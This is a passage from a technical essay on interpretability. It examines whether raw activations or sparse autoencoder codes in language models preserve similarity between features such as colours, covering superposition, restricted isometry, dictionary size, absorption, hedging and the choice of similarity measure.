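| 8 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 32 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The regular pentagon reaches its limit, which is √(2/5), or 0.63.

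This is a calculation about an idealised network, not a measurement. It concerns inner products over all pairs of inputs, and nobody knows n for a trained language model. It also relies on the theorem's assumptions, of which the least worrying is probably that features average zero. A feature that is either present or absent can't average zero, but a rare one comes close, and the features in the simulations were never negative, so they didn't average zero either. The assumption that features are uncorrelated matters much more.

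### Features that occur together

December and Christmas are correlated, though French, dogs and dates may be nearly independent. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied how correlation affects packing by compressing real text. They took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of text. Then they trained a small autoencoder to compress these lists through a narrow layer and rebuild them. The features in this setting are known because they are the words themselves.

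The network had 1,000 dimensions for the 10,000 words and placed some related words closer together than it had to. It arranged the months of the year in a circle, in order, with "Christmas" near December and "summer" near the summer months. This overlap helps with reconstruction because the presence of December raises the estimate for "Christmas", which is often present too. When it isn't, a threshold removes much of the error.

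So the interference in a real network may carry information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) draws the same distinction between incidental interference and structural interference, where features share dimensions because the data make it natural. Structural interference should make the overlaps between features more similar across separately trained networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tested this by training ten small models in each setting and correlating the cosines between feature directions across models. The agreement was only 0.17 to 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, but 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations ran through all the inputs.

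The figures for uncorrelated inputs are better evidence of arbitrary packing than a similar result by Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. They trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features from different random starting points, and found that almost no neuron in one network had a close match in the other. But rotating an arrangement changes every neuron without changing the distances or the cosines between features, so mismatched neurons don't show that the distances differ.

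Structural interference supports the case for raw activations less than it might seem to, because words that occur together needn't be alike. If a network sees many ripe tomatoes, "red" and "round" may end up with overlapping directions, but red should still be closer to orange than to round in a space of visual qualities. The overlap also depends on the layer's width. When Prieto and colleagues widened the layer without changing the words or the text, the directions for the months moved closer to right angles with each other and no longer formed a circle, while the first ten Roman numerals kept their order. If raw distances define the network's quality space, adding neurons changes how alike January and February are, even if the network represents both well before and after.

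### What recoverability preserves

Defenders of raw activations have a better reply. Superposition is useful to a network only if later layers can still recover the features, and the compressed-sensing guarantee of recovery already requires A to roughly preserve distances between sparse lists. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the exact form of this requirement. A matrix A has the restricted isometry property at sparsity s, with constant δ, if

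(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every list x with at most s nonzero entries. In other words, A hardly changes the length of a sparse list. If two inputs each have at most k active features, the difference between their feature lists has at most 2k nonzero entries. So if A has the property at sparsity 2k, it nearly preserves the distance between any two such inputs.

*Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives an equivalent condition, that any s columns of A form a matrix that nearly preserves lengths. The columns are the feature directions, so any s of them must be close to perpendicular. The pentagon fails this condition badly, because comparing the French text with a date to the text with a dog involves three features, and three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. In that comparison, the squared distance shrinks from 3 to 0.15. Random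 directions in a wide enough layer usually meet the condition.

This is compatible with the correlation of 1/3 because most pairs of sparse inputs have almost nothing in common. In a layer with 1,000 neurons and 8,000 features, where each input activates 20 features at equal strength, two random inputs share no features about 95 percent of the time. Their true cosines therefore vary very little, with a standard deviation of 1/√8000, or 0.011. Interference adds an error with a standard deviation of about 1/√1000, or 0.032. This error is small, but it is about three times as large as the variation in the true cosines, so the correlation over all pairs is low.

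The same error hardly matters for inputs that resemble each other. Two inputs that share ten of their twenty features have a true cosine of 0.50 and a raw cosine within about 0.03 of that, which an unrelated pair is unlikely to approach. If they share only one feature, the true cosine is 0.05, and interference can easily hide it. An investigator can therefore trust a raw similarity of 0.5 in this layer, but not an ordering of pairs whose raw similarities are 0.02, 0.00 and −0.04.

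In the worst case, how much superposition distorts distances depends on δ. Longon and colleagues use the condition that δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, for exact recovery of the features. A network close to that limit could stretch some distances by 19 percent and shrink others by 23 percent. Raw activations are then certain to preserve the order of two distances only if one is at least 1.55 times the other. For feature vectors of equal norm, two inputs are certain to appear closer than an unrelated pair only if their true cosine is above about 0.59. If δ is 0.1, a cosine above 0.18 is enough. So features can be recoverable in principle even when raw activations don't reliably preserve moderate similarities.

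It is hard to say where real networks fall. If the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues were the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 300 active at a time, the yardstick would give about 3,500 neurons, before any constant factor. Some language models have similar widths, such as 3,200 for OpenLLaMA-3B and 8,192 for LLaMA-65B. Based on these rough figures, we can't assume that δ is small.

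The reply fits well with Rosenthal's method of chaining small steps. If A nearly preserves the length of each step, it nearly preserves the length of the whole chain, because the proportional error in the total can't be larger than the largest proportional error in a step. An investigator with a gradual series of stimuli from red to yellow could therefore measure along the series and ignore the direct distance between its ends. This works only where such a series exists, and there is no obvious one from French to dogs. The raw distance between those two isn't worth measuring either.

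### Evidence from nearest neighbours

If the reply is right, real networks should agree about which inputs are close even where they disagree about larger distances. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found something like this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. They tested it on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. To estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which image and recomputed each score.

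Before this correction, both global and local agreement rose with the capability of the language model. The correction reduced the correlation between capability and linear CKA, a global measure, from 0.86 to 0.45. The local measure was the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common, and its correlation with capability barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. Liu and colleagues argue that this is consistent with superposition, because linear projections distort global distances but preserve local neighbourhoods.

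Restricted isometry preserves short distances as well as the identity of neighbours, but Gröger and colleagues report that only the identity of neighbours matches across models. They used a version of CKA that counts only very close pairs, and found no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. But this measure may have given almost no weight even to nearest neighbours. If the activations had length 1, as is usual in this kind of comparison, a pair with a cosine of 0.80 would get a weight of about two in a billion at the narrowest setting. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.80 is the average cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour among the 1,024, using the vision model DINOv2. So it seems to be an open question whether short distances also match across models.

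Comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also a coarse test. When Koepke and colleagues searched for neighbours among 15 million inputs instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two models may have different features, however, because images and captions differ in what they contain. Two models of the same kind are a fairer test of packing, and fine neighbourhoods do seem to survive between them. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60 percent of the time, and this held steady as the collection grew to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35 to 45 percent of the time.

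The evidence on global structure is less settled. Under the m/n law, wider networks should agree more if the number of features grows more slowly than the number of neurons, but the corrected scores of Gröger and colleagues show little sign of this. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend. Gröger and colleagues corrected the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the level expected by chance for that maximum depends on the layers whose activations spread over the most dimensions. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation with size of 0.68 into −0.85. At layers fixed in advance, the trend kept its sign after correction. Shi, Han and colleagues also point out that applying any increasing function to all the distances in a space leaves every point's neighbours unchanged, so agreement about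 neighbours gives no information about the scale of the distances.

Another result from Koepke and colleagues is direct evidence against the random-projection model. They compared how six language models from different families rank the similarities of captions within the same image category, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. With eight features per neuron and independent random packing, the expected correlation is 0.11. The formula gives 0.94 only with about sixteen neurons per feature, which would mean no superposition at all. More likely, the packings aren't independent, because the models learned from similar text and so from similar correlations between features. Such comparisons also usually average a language model's activations over all the words of a caption, which makes each state far less sparse than the theory assumes and may let a few broad directions dominate.

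High agreement between networks doesn't show that their raw similarities match their features, though. If two networks represent "red" and "round" with overlapping directions because both were trained on the same examples of tomatoes, their similarity matrices will agree and contain the same interference. Gröger, Koepke and their colleagues compare one network with another, whereas the calculation that gave 1/3 compares a network with its own features. Repeating that calculation in a trained network requires estimates of the feature directions and of the features' values for each input, which means building a dictionary.

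## Building the dictionary and choosing a similarity measure on its codes

To build a dictionary, an investigator chooses a place in the network, a set of inputs, a number of latents, a level of sparsity, and a rule for which latents stay active. Any of these choices can change which inputs count as similar. The investigator must also choose how to compare two codes, and this choice may matter most, because one natural measure reproduces the similarities between raw activations almost exactly.

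### Layer and training data

Dictionaries for language models often describe the residual stream, a running sum that each layer takes as input and adds to. A dictionary trained at one layer covers only what the network represents there. A network that names objects might separate scarlet from crimson in an early layer and merge them in a late one, so the investigator should pick a layer that still has the differences that affect the network's responses. Clark argues that inner states must differ in at least as many ways as the discriminations do, but this doesn't guarantee that a single activation vector contains all those differences, because in a language model information can also travel through the activations for other words.

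The loss is an average over the training data, so representing features that occur often reduces it most. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with artificial data in which some features were much more common than others, and most kinds of dictionary recovered only the most common ones. A dictionary trained on ordinary text may therefore have a latent for red but none for puce.

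Training a dictionary on narrower data can help. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that dictionaries trained on clinical text left smaller errors than Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries trained on broad text for Google's Gemma 2 models. For a colour space, this suggests training on inputs in which colour varies widely. Colour should also vary independently of other properties, since a dictionary trained only on red tomatoes may not separate red from round.

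### Size and sparsity

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they divide the same information differently, so similarities between codes can change with dictionary size.

The level of sparsity, written L0, is the average number of latents active at once. The investigator sets it directly or through the penalty weight λ. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which changing L0 changed what the latents stood for. When too few were active, latents mixed features that tend to occur together, and when too many were active, they mixed features in other ways. The L0 that gave the most accurate decoder directions also differed from the one that gave the most accurate pattern of activity.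 A similarity measure on the codes depends on the pattern of activity, and it also depends on the directions if it uses the decoder.

### Which latents stay active

The original design's penalty on the sum of the code's values, known as an L1 penalty, makes the values too small. Suppose an activation lies at distance a along a single decoder direction of length 1. The loss is then

(a − c)² + λc

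which is lowest at c = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, true values of 1.0 and 0.3 become 0.8 and 0.1. The stronger feature was about three times the weaker one and is now eight times as strong, which alters the similarities between codes. The Gated design reduces this shrinkage by applying the penalty only to the decision about whether a latent is active.

Other designs drop the penalty on size. TopK keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does this across a batch of inputs, so it fixes only the average number of active latents per input. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and leaves values above the threshold unchanged.

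An example with four latents and two inputs, A and B, shows how these rules affect similarity. Before any rule applies, the encoder gives A the values (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1) and B the values (2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.8).

| Rule | Code of A | Code of B | Active latents in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, offset −0.5 | (1.5, 0.4, 0, 0) | (1.5, 1.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 2 of 4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.8) | 2 of 4 |
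| TopK, k = 2 | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.5, 0, 0) | 2 of 2 |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0) | 1 of 3 |

In practice the encoder adapts to its rule during training, so real differences needn't follow this pattern. But training can't change the number of latents that TopK keeps active, so a new one has to displace an old one. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features* that a TopK code therefore can't represent a yellow shovel by adding a latent for yellow to all the latents for a shovel.

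Matryoshka dictionaries address a different problem, called absorption. If a dictionary has latents for both "red" and "scarlet", sparsity favours activating only the scarlet one for a scarlet patch, instead of both. The scarlet patch then shares no colour latent with a brick-red patch. A Matryoshka dictionary consists of nested sets of latents, and each set has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If the smallest set contains the red latent but not the scarlet one, the red latent has to stay active for the scarlet patch. Shi and colleagues report that, in a test that used the first letters of words as features, this design lowered a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. The investigator imposes the hierarchy, though, and the network may not organise its colours that way.

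### Checking the reconstruction

The usual check is the share of variance that the dictionary fails to explain:

unexplained share = average of ‖y − ŷ‖² / average of ‖y − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the average activation. This number can look excellent for a bad reason. Many language models produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few neurons for a few tokens and often depend little on the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

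unexplained share elsewhere ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. They recommend removing that direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction, which cut the error in the remaining variance by about a third for this model.

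Raw activations need a similar correction. If one direction holds 99.9 percent of the variance, it also supplies 99.9 percent of the average squared distance between two inputs. A dictionary might then predict which colours a network can tell apart better than raw activations do, but only because the raw distances mostly measure something other than colour. A fair comparison removes the dominant direction from both.

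Good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right features either. In another test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the artificial data contained 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, all equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained about 67 percent of the variance, but Shi and colleagues report that only three of the true directions had a close match in the dictionary. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the true directions. When some features were more common than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43 percent.

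A more behavioural check replaces the activation with its reconstruction and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. A direction's variance can be a poor guide to its effect on those predictions. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary with 593 latents clustered around a direction that had high variance but almost no effect on the output after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the network's output, with an added term for reconstructing later layers, used two latents for that direction. A similarity measure that counts shared latents can therefore give such a direction far more weight than its effect on the network justifies.

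### What the dictionary leaves out

The dictionary's reconstruction error, e = y − ŷ, is missing from every comparison of codes. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the original activation accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the error's variance, which suggests that dictionaries miss whole groups of directions. Larger dictionaries also mostly did poorly on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

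In the middle layers they examined, the part that the linear map couldn't predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew at fixed sparsity. They suspect that this part doesn't consist of features that a bigger dictionary would find. The evidence supports this only weakly. A new dictionary trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the predictable part.

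For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, their fitted curve for the unexplained share is

0.186 + 2.708 K^(−0.317)

where K is the dictionary size. It gives 31 percent for 16,384 latents and 22 percent for about a million. If the curve continued to hold, no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6 percent.

Even 22 percent is a lot for a quality space. The typical length of the remainder is then √0.22, or 0.47, times an activation's typical distance from the average. Two neighbouring shades are probably much closer together than that, so the whole difference between them could lie in the remainder. Their codes would be identical although the network could tell them apart. The overall score wouldn't reveal this, because most of the variance comes from larger differences, such as those between topics or languages. It would be better to calculate the error for pairs of neighbouring shades:

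average of ‖(yᵢ − yⱼ) − (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)‖² / average of ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²

A value near or above 1 would mean that the dictionary is useless for distinguishing similar colours, even if it reconstructs activations well in general.

An investigator also cannot assume that the network ignores the remainder. When Engels and colleagues added either part of it back to the reconstruction, the network's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Adding ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² to the squared distance between codes would restore the missing differences, but in the form of raw activations, with whatever interference they contain.

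### Four ways to compare codes

Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and city-block distance apply to codes as they do to any other vectors. A fourth common measure, Jaccard overlap, is the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one, regardless of their values. The table compares the code (3, 4, 0) with three others.

| Other code | Cosine | Euclidean | City-block | Jaccard |
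|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 4) | 0.36 | 5.66 | 8.0 | 0.33 |
| (6, 8, 0) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| (3, 4, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

The code (6, 8, 0) has the same active latents at twice the strength. If strength represented saturation, cosine and Jaccard would treat a pale red and a vivid red as the same colour, which rules them out for a space that includes saturation, though they might suit a space for hue alone. The two distances are sensitive to the change in strength, but also to shrinkage. Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations.

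In the last row, a third latent has barely become active, yet the Jaccard overlap drops from 1 to 0.67. A gradual change in hue would therefore produce a series of jumps, whereas a quality space must be smooth where the qualities are. Averaging over many latents would make the jumps smaller. A second problem arises when a language model splits one word into several tokens. Bolik and colleagues count a latent as active for a word if it is active for any of the word's tokens, so a word with more tokens can have more active latents. If one word has 50 active latents and another has 100, their overlap can't exceed 0.5, even if the first set lies entirely within the second.

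The choice between Euclidean and city-block distance depends on whether differences on separate latents add up in the network's own discriminations. They clearly should for pairs of latents that point in opposite directions, for example. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports many such pairs among latents that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Because a latent can't take negative values, the dictionary uses one latent for each half of a line. If one input lies at +2 on the line and another at −1, they are 3 apart and their codes are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The city-block distance between these codes is also 3, but the Euclidean distance is 2.24. Their cosine similarity is 0, the same as for unrelated inputs, although they lie on opposite sides of the same line.

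### The decoder's weighting

None of the four measures uses the decoder directions. A measure that does use them follows directly from the way the decoder works. It computes ŷ = Dc + b′, so for any two inputs

(ŷᵢ − b′)ᵀ(ŷⱼ − b′) = (Dcᵢ)ᵀ(Dcⱼ) = cᵢᵀ(DᵀD)cⱼ

This is the formula for raw similarity under superposition, with the decoder's Gram matrix, DᵀD, in place of G. Apart from the constant b′, the inner product of two reconstructions is therefore the inner product of their codes, weighted by how much the latents' directions overlap. The constant cancels out of distances altogether:

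‖ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ‖² = (cᵢ − cⱼ)ᵀ(DᵀD)(cᵢ − cⱼ)

This distance differs from the raw distance ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ by at most ‖eᵢ‖ + ‖eⱼ‖, so an investigator who trains a dictionary and keeps the decoder's weighting recovers the raw similarities, up to reconstruction error. Liu and colleagues rely on the same fact when they use reconstructions to check their theory, because a reconstruction is a sum of overlapping directions and still contains all the interference between them.

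Comparing codes directly amounts to replacing DᵀD with the identity matrix, which treats every pair of latents as equally unlike. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "red", "scarlet" and "turquoise", each with a direction of length 1. The red and scarlet directions have a cosine of 0.8, and the turquoise direction is at right angles to both. Three patches each activate a different one of these latents with a value of 1.

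| Pair | Similarity by codes | Similarity by decoder weighting | Distance by codes | Distance by decoder weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and scarlet | 0 | 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Red and turquoise | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If we compare only the codes, scarlet is no more similar to red than turquoise is. City-block distance and Jaccard overlap also give both pairs the same score. Weighting by the decoder is clearly better here, but it would also count the overlap between French and dogs in the pentagon, even though that overlap resulted only from packing.

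If the investigator keeps every overlap between dictionary directions, the raw similarities stay almost unchanged, but dropping them all removes real resemblances. A useful measure keeps only some overlaps, so the investigator has to decide which are resemblance and which are interference. Training a dictionary doesn't settle this, because the loss doesn't depend on why two directions overlap.

### Deciding which overlaps count

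The size of the overlap between two latents doesn't reliably show whether their features are similar, so the simplest rule, keeping large overlaps and dropping small ones, could make mistakes. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Among all 134 million pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the largest cosine expected by chance would be about 0.2. Chance therefore doesn't explain a cosine of 0.8, but it could still arise because two features often occur together, as red and round might. A cosine of 0.1 could reflect a faint but real resemblance.

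An investigator also can't edit the overlaps one at a time without risking nonsense. Suppose the latents "pink" and "red" have a cosine of 0.8, as do "red" and "blood", while "pink" and "blood" have one of 0.3. The investigator decides that the last overlap is interference and sets it to zero. The squared distance between the codes (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1.4, 0) is then

1 + 1.96 + 1 − 2(1.12 + 1.12) = −0.52

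and no real distance has a negative square. If pink and blood are both very close to red, they can't be at right angles to each other. There are standard ways to find the nearest valid matrix, but they change the overlaps that the investigator wanted to keep.

**Co-activation.** One could look at which latents tend to be active together. Prieto and colleagues suggest asking whether a pattern in the directions matches how often features occur together, as it did for the months of the year. This helps to explain where an overlap comes from, but it is a poor test of resemblance. Red and round may often be active together without being alike, while a sparse dictionary will seldom activate red and scarlet together because either can do the other's work. (Ising models, which estimate a coupling between each pair of latents from such statistics, may be more useful for continuous qualities.)

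Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues shows that geometry can matter without co-occurrence. They trained a small network to judge the relative positions of American cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, but the network arranged the cities roughly as on a map. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when they kept only the directions for the map coordinates, and to 22 percent when they removed those directions. A rule that discarded overlaps without co-activation would have removed the structure the network relied on.

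A fixed table of overlaps cannot capture their effects, because the same overlap can be useful in some contexts and harmful in others. In an autoencoder for Wikipedia words, related words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 percent of the samples that contained it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a negative offset and ReLU suppressed the false signal for that word.

**Causal separability.** A second approach is based on which properties can vary freely. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a causal inner product, under which the directions for such concepts are at right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it by replacing aᵀb with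 aᵀΣ⁻¹b, where Σ is the covariance of the vectors that a language model uses to score possible next tokens.

The adjustment suits only separable concepts. An object can be red, round, both or neither, so it makes sense to remove the overlap between red and round. But nothing can be scarlet without being red, so these two aren't separable and the rule doesn't determine how similar they should be. The adjustment changes their similarity anyway. Let red be (1, 0) and scarlet be (0.8, 0.6), and suppose the variance across the whole vocabulary is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Their cosine then falls from 0.80 to 0.55, for reasons unrelated to colour. The evidence for the method is also weaker than it first seemed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a space with many dimensions, so finding separable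 concepts at right angles is only weak support.

**Causal effects.** The most promising approach is to measure what later layers do with each direction. Let J be the matrix that records how much each of the network's outputs changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. Adding a small amount of direction d changes the outputs in proportion to Jd. Two directions then count as alike to the extent that they have the same effects, and the weighting becomes

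DᵀJᵀJD

In the example with red at (1, 0) and scarlet at (0.8, 0.6), suppose the outputs depend only on the first coordinate. Red and scarlet then have effects of 1 and 0.8, and the distance between them shrinks from 0.63 to 0.2. If the outputs depend only on the second coordinate, the component the two directions share has no effect, so their overlap shouldn't count.

There is some evidence that effects and variance do differ this much. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that used directions derived from a language model's average sensitivity to its activations. Sixteen of these directions captured only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of a concept's vector. Swapping the captured part for another concept's put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when the rest of the vector was swapped.

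J holds only for small changes, which fits Rosenthal's method of chaining small steps. It also varies from input to input, because a ReLU may block a signal in one context and pass it in another, so it handles the "Beatles" case better than a fixed table could. Using J also requires deciding which outputs to include.

If causal effects determine the similarity measure, however, an investigator no longer needs a dictionary to compute distances. The weighted distance between two codes, ‖J(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)‖, approximates ‖J(yᵢ − yⱼ)‖, which can be computed from raw activations without choosing a dictionary size or losing the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The investigator could still use the dictionary to name directions and help choose which ones to test.

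## Checking how the result changes with dictionary size

A larger dictionary can change the similarities between codes because it captures information that a smaller one missed. It can also change them by describing the same information with different latents, in which case the investigator has learned nothing new about the network.

### Coloured shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one. If every active latent has the value 1, the codes have these cosine similarities:

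| Pair | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square and blue circle | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue square and red square | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue square and red circle | 0 | 0 |

With nine latents, any two distinct coloured shapes are equally dissimilar, so the codes show whether two inputs are the same but not how similar they are.

This change lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the directions for blue (b) and square (s) have length 1 and are at right angles, and the activation for a blue square is b + s. Both dictionaries can reconstruct this activation perfectly. The six-latent dictionary uses two latents with a value of 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. The nine-latent dictionary has a direction of length 1 pointing along b + s, so it uses one latent with a value of √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

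The lost resemblance is still present in the decoder directions. The blue-square direction is (b + s)/√2. If t is the direction for circle, the blue-circle direction is (b + t)/√2, and their inner product is 1/2. Weighting the codes by the decoder therefore gives the same similarities for both dictionaries, but only by restoring the raw similarities.

The example also assumes that colour and shape always have the same strength. If a pale blue square has an activation of 0.3b + s, that activation points in a different direction from a vivid blue square's, and a single blue-square latent can't reconstruct both exactly. So combining features makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate when their strengths vary independently, as the saturation of a colour and the clarity of a shape might.

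### What a larger dictionary adds

Several narrower latents in a larger dictionary can replace one latent in a smaller dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, for digits and for ordinary text encoded in base64.

To find out how much of a larger dictionary is new, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, a method that inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent is novel if adding it lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now represents it twice. They call such a latent a reconstruction latent and use it to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

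They applied this to their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries and to two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Testing every combination would take too long, so they compared the decoder direction of each latent in the larger dictionary with all those in the smaller one and took the highest cosine. They counted a latent as novel if that cosine was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma.

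In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match among the 768 latents in the smallest dictionary. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had cosines of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, error was 0.589 higher than usual for the smaller dictionary and 0.293 higher for the larger one. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and their codes can miss differences between inputs.

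The remaining latents mostly represent information already in the smaller dictionary. Swapping them in reduced the average number of active latents. Some closely resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square" latents. These latents can change the similarities between codes without adding information.

The boundary between the two kinds of latent isn't sharp. Leask and colleagues chose the cosine thresholds after exploring the data, and a threshold of 0.4 for GPT-2 would have counted fewer latents as novel. Their evidence that small dictionaries miss something is stronger than their evidence for how much they miss.

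### Taking latents apart

If larger dictionaries combine features, it should be possible to separate those features again. Leask and colleagues tested this with meta-SAEs, which are sparse autoencoders trained on the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder. They described each direction in the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents with about four of 2,304 "meta-latents".

A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and one for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary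 dictionary of similar size.

This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries can be divided further, but weaker evidence about what the parts are. The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. An investigator could compare inputs by their meta-latents, so that Einstein and another physicist would again have something in common. But the investigator would also have to choose the size of the meta-SAE, so the result would still depend on a choice of dictionary size.

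### Absorption

Splitting a feature does the least harm when the split is even. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a dictionary with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with an uppercase "L". They don't consider this a problem, because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail might be useful.

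Feature absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in a latent that otherwise seems reliable. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, a latent responded to most words starting with "s" but not to "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", but it was active at about five times the strength, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing this latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

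The network therefore still represented "short" as starting with "s" and used that information, but the code no longer showed it. Suppose "sand", "soup" and "short" should each activate the "s" latent and one latent of their own. Every pair would then have a cosine of 1/2. After absorption, "sand" and "soup" still have a cosine of 1/2, but "short" has a cosine of 0 with both, the same as with "tall". Only the row and column for "short" would be wrong in a similarity matrix, so an investigator who checked a few other words would not notice the error.

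Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and it increased with both dictionary size and sparsity. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same trend. It reports that in some very sparse dictionaries, no latent represented the first letter properly and no other latent absorbed the missing cases. A low absorption score can therefore mean that the dictionary never learned the feature.

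### Hedging

Using a smaller dictionary creates a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, the latent for one tends to include part of the feature that has no latent of its own.

Their toy example has two perpendicular features and a single latent. The second feature occurs only with the first, and on a fifth of the occasions when the first does. Let t be the angle by which the latent's direction tilts from the first feature towards the second. If the latent reads and writes along the same direction, its average squared error on inputs containing the first feature is

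0.8 sin²t + 0.2(1 − sin 2t)

This is lowest when tan 2t = 1/2, or t ≈ 13 degrees, where the direction contains about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. That matches the training results. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixing doesn't make the latent active more often.

If the features are "red" and "scarlet", a brick-red patch activates the mixed latent at 0.97 and a scarlet patch activates it at 1.20. The dictionary has turned a difference in hue into a difference in strength, which an investigator might mistake for a difference in saturation. Cosine similarity and Jaccard overlap would not show the difference. When two features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. A "red" latent that includes some negative blue would activate too weakly on purple for the amount of red in it.

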